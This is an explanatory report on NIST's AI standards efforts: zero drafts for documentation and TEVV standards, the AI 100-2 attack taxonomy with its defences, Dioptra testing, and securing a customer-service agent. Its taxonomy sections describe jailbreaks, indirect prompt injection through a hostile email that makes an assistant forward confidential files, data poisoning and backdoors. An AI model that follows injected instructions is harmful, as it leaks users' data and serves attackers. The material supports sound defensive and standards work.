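Dominance is still an awkward goal in a body where every country has one vote. NIST wrote in 2024 that organizations are more likely to adopt standards they see as neutral, "without favoring specific nations or technology solutions". A foreign delegate who hears that Washington wants to dominate has a reason to distrust even a technically excellent American proposal. Supporters of the new language could rightly answer that rivals also use standards to gain an advantage and that other delegations already know the United States has interests, but neither point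 explains how announcing the goal would win votes.

The 2026 presentation also invites Americans to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work". If "ill-founded" means scientifically weak, the 2024 plan recommended the same thing. But the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells officials to use standards bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Under that policy, an American delegation could oppose a sound test method because of the country that proposed it, although the readiness questions provide no grounds for doing so.

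## Writing a draft before the standards committee starts

A standards committee can spend years settling the scope, terms and wording of one document. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot to do much of that work in advance. For each topic, NIST writes a "zero draft", a full preliminary text based on public input, and submits it to a standards developing organization (SDO) as a proposal for a standard.

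NIST wanted to solve two problems that people kept raising. AI standards arrive slowly while the technology changes fast, and they need knowledge from people who rarely sit on standards committees, including people whom AI systems affect. These problems are hard to solve together because a larger committee usually takes longer to agree. NIST therefore tries to collect the wider input first, in ways that demand less of people than committee membership. Anyone can email comments, and outside groups can organize listening sessions. NIST also consults its AI consortium and its working group on AI standards, according to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a 2026 presentation by the official who leads NIST's AI standards group.

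The process has five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks which ones should come first and what the drafts should build on.
2. It publishes an outline or concept paper for each topic it selects.
3. It takes comments and writes a first draft.
4. It revises the draft through further rounds of comment.
5. It submits the result to an SDO.

NIST offered four topics and chose two: documentation of AI datasets and models, and TEVV. The other two were a map of the parts of AI systems and their terminology, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. NIST says it chose based on public input and adjusted the topics to reduce overlap with existing standards projects. All four topics fall under subjects that NIST had graded urgent and ready in 2024, so readiness alone can't explain the choice. Overlap may have counted against the terminology topic, since SC 42 was already amending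 its own terminology standard. NIST may return to the two remaining topics if it extends the pilot.

### The route through INCITS/AI and SC 42

NIST plans to submit both documents to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI then decides whether to propose each one as a new international project. Under ISO and IEC rules, SC 42 normally accepts a project only if at least two-thirds of the member countries voting approve it and several countries promise to supply experts. If the project goes ahead, those experts edit the text, and the national bodies comment and vote on later versions. A zero draft can therefore be rejected before the international work begins or change substantially during it.

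NIST doesn't expect to maintain either document after handing it over. It promised in its *Outline* (2025) for the TEVV draft to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor". A year later, it wrote in the documentation draft that it expected to "contribute heavily" while being "just one voice among many". These statements are compatible because NIST gets no extra vote. But officials who wrote the text and have time to defend it will probably have more influence than most other contributors.

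By the end of July 2026, NIST had submitted neither document to an SDO. The documentation draft was then open for comment until 16 September, and NIST described the next revision as "possibly final". It had published only the outline of the TEVV document.

### What the documentation draft contains

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers the information that an organization publishes about an AI dataset or model. The draft, numbered AI 300-1, also applies when the dataset or model stays private. It follows ISO conventions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The requirements apply only to organizations that choose to claim conformity.

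The first half covers the possible effects of documentation and how to produce it. Amironesei and Dunietz describe effects such as trust, release speed and help to attackers as variables, because the same effect can suit one organization and harm another. For example, the developer of a free model may want strangers to build on it, while a company guarding a product may not. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend starting the documentation while the dataset or model is still being designed, and appointing someone to coordinate the writing but not do all of it.

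They also discuss conflicts between good qualities. For example, more detail about training data helps a buyer judge a model, but it may expose the people in the data, and it makes the document harder to read and keep current.

The second half contains two templates, with seven main fields for datasets and eight for models.

| Field | Dataset | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
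| Intended use | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | (no such field) |
| Design | (no such field) | Optional |
| Training | (no such field) | Optional |
| Evaluation | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Optional |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

The templates differ mainly in how they cover origins. In the dataset template, the provider describes what the data contains and how it was collected and processed. In the model template, the provider describes the model's structure and training, and any information about the training data should follow the dataset template.

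The basic template requires only the identifying descriptors, so a document that names a model precisely and contains nothing else would conform. Amironesei and Dunietz kept the requirements this light because the templates are meant to work for every kind of organization and model. They expect stricter rules to come from "profiles", which anyone can write for a particular industry, country or level of risk. A profile can add fields or make an optional field required, but it can't loosen the basic template. An organization that claims conformity has to state whether it means the basic template or a particular profile. A buyer should look for that statement first, because a profile can require much more than the basic template.

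The draft's two default profiles, each with more than 60 subfields, are stricter about datasets than about models. If people have publicly traced harm to a dataset or similar ones, the provider must include an analysis of risks and impacts. For a model, the same analysis is only recommended. A dataset with a defined purpose must also come with an assessment of whether it suits that purpose, while evaluation results for a model are only recommended. Amironesei and Dunietz don't explain the difference. If the concern is harm, it seems that models should face the stricter requirements, since a hospital or bank uses the model, not the dataset.

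### An invented example

Suppose a company sells TriageAid, an invented model that reads a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs and suggests one of five levels of urgency. A short document based on the model template might contain these entries, with two alternatives for the evaluation field:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | TriageAid 2.1, released by Northfield Health on 4 May 2026. |
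| Intended use | Suggests an urgency level for adults arriving at an emergency department. A nurse makes the decision. Not for children or telephone advice. |
| Training | Records of 410,000 adult visits to six city hospitals, 2018–2023. A separate dataset document gives details. |
| Evaluation: adequate | Tested on 20,000 visits to two rural hospitals that supplied no training data. Senior nurses judged that 1,000 of these patients needed immediate care. The model rated 60 of the 1,000 (6%) as less urgent. Among the 300 who were over 80, it did so for 27 (9%). |
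| Evaluation: useless | Rigorously tested, with industry-leading accuracy across diverse clinical settings. |

The adequate entry covers the most dangerous mistake, which is making an emergency wait. A hospital can compare the test patients with its own, and a statistician can use the raw counts to work out how uncertain the percentages are. The entry still omits how often the model rates minor cases too high, an error that could delay everyone else.

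A hospital can't check anything in the useless entry. Even a correct figure for overall accuracy could mislead, because a model that missed all 1,000 emergencies could still be right about 95% of the patients.

The useless entry arguably doesn't conform to the template either, since the evaluation field is for evidence and the entry is only a claim. But the field is optional, and the default model profile only recommends filling it in, so the company could conform by deleting the entry.

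A hospital might also run TriageAid inside software with a fixed rule that moves every patient with chest pain to the front of the queue. That rule could affect a patient more than anything in the model, but the draft doesn't cover it. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, and leave documenting whole systems to future work.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to that exclusion, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group argued that many of the biggest risks come from how components interact, and pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems. It asked NIST to at least acknowledge the subject's importance and commit to future work on it.

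NIST originally included systems as a possible part of this topic, but its *Extended Outline* (September 2025) proposed dropping them. In the July 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz cite a "dearth of literature" to build a standard on. They also see no principled way to include some components, such as filters on a model's output, without covering the whole system, and they invite suggestions. So the Center got an acknowledgment that the work remains to be done, but no commitment from NIST to do it.

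Other commenters wanted concrete examples. The draft has no completed templates yet, but NIST asks reviewers what kind of examples would help and is considering a machine-readable example for the final version.

### The outline on testing and evaluation

NIST treats evaluation as the general term in TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). It covers any documented determination of how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with different aims, and testing is one of many evaluation methods.

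To verify TriageAid, for example, the company might check that it always returns one of the five levels within two seconds, as its specification requires. To validate it, a hospital would check how well it serves the hospital's own patients and staff. Either might run a test, which follows a strict, repeatable procedure, such as scoring the model on 20,000 past visits. Interviewing nurses about whether they trust the suggestions would also be evaluation, but not testing.

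In NIST's sequence, an organization starts with its own needs and the concerns of others with a stake in the system. It turns these into objectives and requirements that can be assessed, and only then selects methods that its budget, skills and technology allow. It should repeat the evaluation when the system or its surroundings change enough to make the old results doubtful.

Most of the difficulty is in turning a broad aim into something measurable. NIST gives the example of an organization that wants a secure system but examines only the model. The organization's findings could be accurate and still miss a weakness in the servers. A hospital could make a similar mistake with TriageAid if it wanted safer care but measured only how often nurses accepted the model's suggestions.

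The outline prescribes no particular tests because NIST considers the methods too unsettled. NIST also notes that evaluators generally can't formally verify large models, that many results will be probabilities, and that a system can behave differently once people start to use it. Evaluators may never be able to fully assess some aims, such as certain disputed ethical ones. NIST therefore plans to cover methods in an appendix, including their inputs, outputs and weaknesses, and to leave detailed testing rules to other ISO/IEC standards.

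The outline gives firmer advice on reporting. Evaluators should explain what they couldn't measure, how uncertain their results are, how widely those results apply, and why they prioritized one objective over another. If the standard keeps this advice, readers could check whether a report follows it even when they can't repeat the evaluation.

### What commenters wanted from the TEVV draft

Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, welcomed the decision not to prescribe methods but thought the outline treated TEVV as all of AI evaluation. It wanted NIST to cover benchmarking, open-ended exploration and studies of real-world effects as separate approaches.

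NIST's definition of evaluation is already broad enough for most of these, because it allows both numbers and qualitative judgments. Exploration is harder to fit in, because the definition assumes that the evaluator starts with criteria, and someone who probes a model for surprises has no criterion for a failure that nobody has thought of yet.

Hugging Face also asked for more measurement science, including checks on whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to and gives similar results when repeated. It wanted safeguards against test questions leaking into training data. It also asked NIST to build on "model cards", the short documents that many developers already publish with their models, instead of creating a parallel format.

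TechNet (2025) praised NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods but also asked for several fairly prescriptive additions. It wanted red-teaming, which the outline leaves to an appendix, to become a core step for high-risk systems. It also proposed a library of mathematically defined metrics and a common scale for the severity of flaws, like the one security teams use for software. Organizations would still choose which metrics to use, so these requests don't quite contradict the praise, but they suggest that even supporters of a flexible framework want something more definite.

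The outline also included little specifically about the most advanced general-purpose models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) contrasts them with a system that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, where developers know the inputs, the outputs and roughly what can go wrong. General-purpose models have no such limits, so the Forum, a nonprofit supported by AI companies, asked for an appendix on them and a clearer distinction between models and complete systems. It suggested drawing on its own technical reports. These reflect useful experience, but they also describe how the Forum's members already work, so NIST would need other sources to judge whether those practices are good enough.

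NIST had not published a full TEVV draft by the end of July 2026, so these commenters could not yet see whether NIST had used their answers. The work seems to be continuing, since the Cloud Security Alliance says the AI consortium that NIST renamed in May 2026 has a task group for the TEVV zero draft.

NIST released the TEVV-Athlon draft in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organizations can use to build their own evaluations. It is a separate document from the zero draft, though the two cover a similar subject.

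### Whether a head start helps

One worry about the pilot is that a thorough government text will anchor the committee. Delegates who receive finished definitions and tables are likely to edit them rather than ask whether they want a different document. The scope may be especially hard to change. A delegate can easily propose another field for the model template, but extending the document to cover whole systems would mean redoing much of the work.

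NIST can answer that somebody always writes the first draft, and that if a company or a small group of experts wrote it, the public might have no chance to comment. SC 42 can also reject or rewrite whatever it receives, which is a good answer to the charge that NIST controls the result. But the draft still anchors the committee's work, because the pilot saves time only if the committee keeps much of the text. Early commenters therefore gain influence over people who join later, including foreign delegates who may never have heard of NIST's consultation. Once the draft reaches SC 42, people must again participate through national bodies, with the costs that kept many of them away in the first place.

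The complaint that a framework without methods settles little seems mostly right for anyone who wants to compare products. Two companies could follow the TEVV outline faithfully, choose different tests and publish results that can't be compared. Common terms would still help. A hospital whose contract requires "validation" could insist on evidence from its own kind of patients, and the supplier couldn't offer a check against the specification instead. NIST also has a fair reason for leaving methods out, since a test fixed in an international standard might be out of date before the standard appeared. But the framework can do less without them, and buyers will still need more specific standards under it.

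The pilot has also been slow, even though it is meant to speed up standards development. NIST took 16 months from the announcement to publish its first draft, and a year after the TEVV outline it had no full draft on that topic. The committee work comes on top of this, and ISO projects commonly take up to three years. Some delay is understandable in a pilot, and careful preparation could shorten the later stages, but nobody can tell whether the pilot saves time overall until SC 42 has taken a document through to publication. Neither document had reached INCITS/AI by the end of July 2026.

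## Classifying attacks on AI systems and testing defences

NIST AI 100-2 provides common names for attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the training data, fooling a working model with an altered image, or hiding instructions in a document that the system later reads. Each of these calls for a different response, so a security report needs to identify the kind of attack.

The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), covers attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data. It excludes ordinary break-ins, which existing cybersecurity taxonomies cover, and unintentional failures.

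### The dimensions of an attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions:

- *Type of system.* Predictive AI sorts or scores things, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces text, images or other content.
- *Stage of the life cycle.* The attacker interferes either while the model is in training or after its deployment.
- *Goal.* An availability breakdown keeps other people from using the system reliably. An integrity violation makes the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants. A privacy compromise reveals restricted information, including details of the training data or the model. With generative AI, an attacker may also aim at misuse, which means getting around restrictions that the owner placed on the system.
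- *Capabilities.* The attacker may control training data, labels, model parameters, source code, inputs, or outside material that the system reads. Some attackers can only send queries.
- *Knowledge.* A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between.

Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to find out how a system copes with the worst case.

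The main classes of attack combine these dimensions in different ways.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a working model gets it wrong | Stickers that make a vision system misread a road sign |
| Poisoning | Interferes with training, through the data or the model's parameters | Corrupting the examples from which a malware detector learns |
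| Privacy attack | Extracts restricted information from a model | Working out whether a patient's record was in the training data |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with data, models or components that others will build on | Publishing a model with a hidden flaw |
| Direct prompting | Uses the system and writes requests that defeat the owner's intentions | A "jailbreak" that gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question |
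| Indirect prompt injection | Places instructions in material that the system reads while serving somebody else | A web page that makes an assistant recommend a fraudulent product |

Poisoning has several forms. Availability poisoning worsens a model's results on inputs in general, while targeted poisoning changes them for a few chosen inputs. In backdoor poisoning, the model learns to react to a trigger that the attacker can later add to an input, such as a small patch in a picture.

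Both kinds of prompting attack work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets text typed into a web form act as a command to a database.

### A spam filter trained on tampered data

Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every week on messages its staff have sorted. An outsider sends messages meant to corrupt the next version, and the updated filter rejects much of the company's ordinary mail.

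1. *Type of system:* predictive, because the filter sorts messages.
2. *Stage:* training, even though the company notices the damage only after deployment.
3. *Goal:* an availability breakdown, because the filter has become useless to everyone.
4. *Capabilities:* control of some training data but not of the labels, since staff did the sorting. This makes it a "clean-label" attack.
5. *Knowledge:* black-box if the outsider knew only that the filter learns from incoming mail, or gray-box if they also knew what kind of algorithm it uses.

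The full name is therefore clean-label poisoning aimed at availability. The taxonomy's index lists it as NISTAML.012 under both availability and integrity, so a report should state the goal as well as the number.

If the filter had worked normally except for letting one scammer's messages through, the attacker's goal would have been an integrity violation and the attack would have been targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024). A routine accuracy check could easily miss that exception, though it would probably catch a filter that rejects ordinary mail.

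Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. The filter kept learning from new messages after its release, as did Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than a day.

### An assistant that reads a hostile email

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's email. One message contains instructions for the assistant, which follows them and forwards confidential files to the sender.

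1. *Type of system:* generative. The assistant is also an agent, since it can send files.
2. *Stage:* deployment, because nobody tampered with the training.
3. *Goal:* a privacy compromise. The attack also violates integrity, since the assistant carried out the sender's task.
4. *Capabilities:* control of a resource. The sender could put a message where the assistant would read it but had no direct access to the assistant.
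5. *Knowledge:* black-box is probably enough, since the sender may only have guessed that an assistant reads the mail.

The method of this attack is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), and the result is a compromised connected resource (NISTAML.039). Because the instructions took over an agent, it is also agent hijacking, for which CAISI has built its own tests.

If the employee had typed the instructions themselves to get files they weren't allowed to see, the attack would have been direct prompting, and the company could have responded by suspending their account. With the hostile email, the employee is the victim, and suspending the account wouldn't stop the next message.

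### The 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions

The 2023 edition, which NIST published in January 2024, already separated predictive from generative AI and used most of the same classes. For the 2025 edition, NIST restructured the part on generative AI and added the numbered index. In the presentation *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025), the taxonomy's first author, said the index would let people refer to attacks precisely, help companies build products that check compliance, and support university courses.

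The 2023 edition classed harmful use as "abuse", which meant repurposing a generative system for the attacker's own ends, such as promoting hate speech. The 2025 edition replaces this with "misuse enablement", which means deliberately getting around the owner's technical restrictions. Writing propaganda with an unrestricted model would have counted as abuse under the old definition but is not an attack under the new one. The new definition is easier to apply, because an evaluator can check whether a user bypassed a restriction without judging the content. It also makes the category depend on which uses the owner chose to restrict.

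The 2025 edition also drops a section on model files that can run hidden code when opened. NIST may have considered this an ordinary software flaw, but the danger remained, and Vassilev still covered it in his presentation. Anyone using the taxonomy as a supply-chain checklist would need to add this risk back.

The draft third edition by Hamin keeps the same overall structure, but according to NIST (2026) it focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. This fills a gap, since the 2025 edition's section on agents is only two paragraphs long. Vassilev described the taxonomy as "maintained annually", but the draft came almost 20 months after the previous edition, a long time in a field where agents have gone from research projects to everyday products.

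### How it fits with ATLAS and the OWASP lists

NIST wrote the taxonomy for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. The 2025 edition had contributors from NIST, Northeastern University, the technology company Cisco and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems.

Security teams also use ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. It lists attackers' tactics in sequence, from gathering information to causing harm, and includes case studies. Vassilev and colleagues take several examples from it, including one in which people submitted altered ransomware samples to the VirusTotal service, causing it to misclassify that ransomware family.

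OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes lists of the top risks for developers to check. Its list for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first, but also includes design faults such as giving a system more power than it needs. Vassilev said NIST was working with OWASP on the security of agents.

An investigator of the hostile email could use NIST's taxonomy to name the attack, ATLAS to help reconstruct the attacker's steps, and the OWASP list to identify the design fault that made the damage possible, which was letting an assistant that reads strangers' mail also send files.

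### What the taxonomy leaves out

The taxonomy doesn't rank attacks by likelihood or damage. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. This is reasonable for a taxonomy, but a company with a small security budget still has to decide which attacks to prioritise.

The taxonomy also follows the research literature, which may not reflect what attackers usually do. Much of the section on evasion concerns mathematical methods for finding the smallest change that fools a model. But when researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, including with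 masks and pictures of other people. A defender who prepared only for the mathematical attacks would have missed many of these.

The index has problems too. Four of its five top-level categories are attackers' goals, but the fifth, supply-chain attacks, is a route they could use to reach any of those goals. Model poisoning has three numbers, depending on the category. Two numbers for availability attacks, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, appear in the text but not in the index. In June 2025 NIST acknowledged in its catalogue an error on the index's first page and left the correction to a future update. For now, it is safer to cite an attack by name as well as by number.

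### Defences against evasion

Defences against evasion have a poor record. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers often test a new defence against weak attacks, and others then break it with stronger ones. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another defeated 13 defences by designing attacks for each of them. Three approaches have held up better:

- *Adversarial training* adds altered examples, with the correct labels, to the training data. It makes a model more resistant, especially if the examples come from strong attacks. It is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
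- *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the result, but only for some inputs and only for certain ways of measuring the change. It also costs accuracy.
- *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a model's answer stays the same for every input within a given range. The guarantee is strong, but the method is costly, hard to apply to large models, and restricted in the operations it can handle.

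The guarantees cover only small changes to an input. A proof that a face-recognition system tolerates slight changes in pixels doesn't show that it can withstand a disguise such as a wig. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get past ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

### Defences against poisoning and supply-chain attacks

A developer can often detect availability poisoning by watching for a fall in accuracy, but removing the bad data before training is better. Data sanitization does this by identifying examples that differ from the rest or make the model worse. It works less well when the attacker uses only a few inconspicuous examples. A developer can also train several models on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote, which limits the influence of any one part.

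Targeted poisoning is harder to stop because the model behaves normally on almost all inputs. Restricting access to the training data helps, but developers of large models collect much of it from the internet, where nobody controls all of it. The 2023 edition cites research in which poisoning 0.001% of a dataset, equivalent to 10,000 examples per billion, caused targeted failures.

Defenders can look for backdoors by trying to reconstruct the trigger or by inspecting the finished model. Most of these methods assume a fixed trigger in an image classifier, so they struggle with triggers that vary or depend on meaning. One inspection method also requires training thousands of models for comparison. Researchers have shown that without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data.

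Supply-chain attacks are a risk when developers use data or models made by others. A publisher can release a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, for each file in a dataset so that users can check that their copies match. This detects files replaced after publication, but not files that were already compromised when published. Backdoors in a model can also survive further fine-tuning or safety training. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm from bad outputs.

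### Defences against privacy attacks

The strongest defence here is differential privacy, the subject of NIST's SP 800-226. A developer adds carefully chosen random noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the result. In the basic version, a number called ε sets the limit:

P(result with a person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so an attacker learns very little about whether the record was there. But a small ε requires a lot of noise, which makes the model less accurate, so developers often choose larger values. The release of the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, which allows a result to be about 330 million times as likely and so guarantees almost no privacy.

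The actual protection may be far better than the formula's worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend measuring it as well, for example by planting recognizable fake records in the training data and checking whether an attacker can detect them.

Differential privacy limits attacks that reconstruct records or reveal who was in the data. It doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model through queries. Researchers have also had poor results using it to hide general facts about the data, such as the share of patients with a certain disease. Limiting or monitoring queries makes copying harder, but a determined attacker with enough resources can get around these measures.

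### Defences against prompting attacks

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests or to give some instructions priority over others. They can also mark untrusted text, use a second model to screen inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users. These measures make attacks harder, but in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still considered current models "highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection. A screening model can also be attacked, and it may miss the same attacks as the model it screens.

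Their more useful advice is to assume that some attacks will succeed. For the hostile email, a company could have one model read messages without being able to send anything, and pass only certain kinds of information to a separate model with more permissions. The injected instructions might still spoil the summary, but they would be much less likely to get files out of the company. This approach is more dependable than another filter because it doesn't rely on the model detecting an attack, but it also makes the assistant less capable.

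### Trade-offs and theoretical limits

Many of these defences reduce accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to maximize accuracy, robustness, fairness and other good qualities at once. They recommend comparing defences on several qualities. If one model is more accurate and another is more robust, the organization has to decide which matters more for its purpose.

Defences also face mathematical limits. Detecting altered inputs is essentially as hard as classifying them correctly. No method can reliably recognize unfamiliar data if it overlaps with familiar data. Under one theoretical result, if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger that behaviour, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it still leaves the model open to attack.

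In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced another proof, which extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel, the mathematician who showed that mathematics contains truths its own rules can't prove. NIST presented the result as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

Vassilev said in his presentation that the earlier results made security "intractable". The 2025 edition is rightly more measured. A proof that a harmful prompt exists doesn't show how to find it, and testing can help eliminate enough easy attacks that most people would find the rest too much trouble. But the proofs do mean that passing a test doesn't guarantee security, which matters most where a single successful attack could do great harm.

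### Testing a defence with Dioptra

Dioptra, NIST's open-source test software, lets people measure what an attack does to a model and how much a defence helps. NIST built it for developers testing their own models, buyers comparing products, auditors and researchers. It has a web interface for setting up tests, a library of plugins (small pieces of Python code that each do one task), a job queue, "worker" programs that run the jobs, and a database that records what happened.

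An experiment runs in four steps:

1. The user chooses or writes plugins, for example to load images, train a model, carry out an attack and measure accuracy.
2. The user links them into a workflow and decides which settings to vary, such as the strength of the attack.
3. The user submits a job to the queue, and a worker runs it.
4. Dioptra saves the settings and results, so that somebody else can repeat the test or change one part of it.

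Suppose a city wants to test a model that recognizes road signs. It runs 1,000 images through the original model and through a version with adversarial training, with and without an evasion attack. The figures here are invented:

| Model | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 960 (96%) | 210 (21%) |
| With adversarial training | 890 (89%) | 620 (62%) |

The defence lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points on ordinary images and raises it by 41 under attack. If every mistake were equally bad, the defence would be worth using once attackers had altered more than about 15% of the images. Hardly any city has that many doctored road signs, so the original model is better on this measure. But an attacker can choose the sign where a mistake does the most damage, and a city might accept more everyday errors to prevent that, or look for a better defence.

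The city should also design the attack against the defended model, using full knowledge of how the defence works, because reusing altered images created with the original model may make the defence look better than it is. Even if the city does this, 62% is an upper limit on how well the model would do against the worst possible attack of that kind, because somebody may find a stronger one.

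## Securing an AI system with NIST's cybersecurity guidance

Suppose Alderway, a fictional camping-goods retailer with 45 employees, buys an AI agent for its customer-service mailbox. The agent reads each message, looks up the customer's record, sends a reply and can issue refunds. A software vendor built it on a model from a large AI developer. Alderway wants to know how to secure the agent, but NIST's guidance is spread across several documents, most of them unfinished.

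| Alderway's question | NIST document | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the supplier build the software securely? | SP 800-218A | Final, July 2024 |
| Which security aims come first? | Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Which safeguards does the agent need? | SP 800-53, with overlays for AI | Catalogue final, overlays at the outline stage |
| Whose permission does the agent carry? | Agent identity project | Concept paper, February 2026 |
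| What kind of attack was that? | AI 100-2 | Final 2025 edition, new draft out for comment |

SP 800-218A is final, but NIST wrote it mainly for developers. A company that deploys an agent can use NIST's final guidance on general computer security, but NIST has only drafts and plans for guidance specific to agents.

### What to ask the supplier

SP 800-218A supplements NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing software with fewer security flaws. The practices fall into four groups: preparing the organization, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. SP 800-218A keeps these groups and adds tasks and advice for AI. For example, it recommends that developers guard a model's weights (its trained parameters) as carefully as its source code, check training data for signs of poisoning before using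 it, and record where the data came from, if known.

NIST wrote SP 800-218A for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on them, and companies that buy those systems. Alderway is a buyer, so it should mainly ask the vendor which model the agent uses, who can change it, how the vendor tested it against hostile instructions in an email, and how soon the vendor will report a flaw. Alderway should put the answers in the contract, because NIST doesn't certify suppliers and a vendor can claim to follow SP 800-218A after skipping half the tasks. The contract should also name the edition of the underlying framework, since NIST published a draft revision in December 2025. If Alderway's own programmer connects the agent to the customer database, the advice for system builders also applies to that work.

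SP 800-218A does not cover the deployment or operation of AI systems. Even if the vendor followed every practice in it, Alderway could still give the agent access to every customer's record.

### Setting priorities with the Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists the outcomes that a security program should achieve, from keeping an inventory of software to recovering after an attack. A "community profile" applies the framework to needs that many organizations share, and NIST has already made profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. The one for AI, which Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) drafted as *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, has three focus areas:

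- *Secure* is about protecting the AI systems that an organization uses. One of the examples in Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* is customer service, so Alderway's agent belongs here.
- *Defend* is about using AI for security work, such as detecting threats or responding to incidents. It would apply if Alderway bought an AI tool to screen its mail for fraud. That tool would also need protection under Secure.
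- *Thwart* is about resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to write targeted phishing messages or malware that adapts. It would apply to Alderway even if the company had no AI of its own.

The same outcome can lead to different work in each area. Under Secure, Alderway would add the agent, its model version and its accounts to the software inventory. Under Thwart, it might train staff to call back before acting on an unusual payment request, even if the caller sounds like their manager.

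The December 2025 text is an "initial preliminary draft", a stage before the initial public draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026 and NIST planned to release the public draft later that year, but the preliminary text appears to be the latest version. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs (*NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, 2026). That may happen once the profile is final, but for now Alderway can use it as a checklist and would be unwise to promise customers that it conforms to the profile.

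### Choosing controls

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, with more than a thousand entries counting optional enhancements. A companion document sorts the security controls into baselines for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact. A control overlay is a selection from the catalogue adapted to one kind of system.

In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five AI use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In an annotated outline, NIST (2026) describes how it makes them. It matches the attacks in AI 100-2 to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls an organization should already have, and tailors its selection to the use case.

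The outline covers predictive AI and includes 11 sample controls. For "least privilege", the rule that nobody gets more access than a task requires, it recommends giving each automated service its own identity and access only to specific data. NIST keeps the wording of each sample control and adds only explanation, plus a suggested value for one setting that the catalogue leaves open. NIST lists another 48 controls that it may include, from event logging to voltage regulation, and invites proposals for controls that the catalogue lacks.

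NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay in late 2025, then moved the target to between April and June 2026. On 20 October 2026, the renamed project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the concept paper and the outline. NIST plans to cover agents last and expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Alderway therefore has to choose its own controls for now.

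### Whose permission the agent carries

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars: industry-led standards and American leadership in international committees, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the planned research includes security evaluations that consumers can use to compare agents, and these could help a company like Alderway choose a product.

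So far the initiative has produced more consultation than guidance. In March 2026 NIST listed guidelines on agent security as "upcoming", but its list of CAISI announcements still did not include them as of late November.

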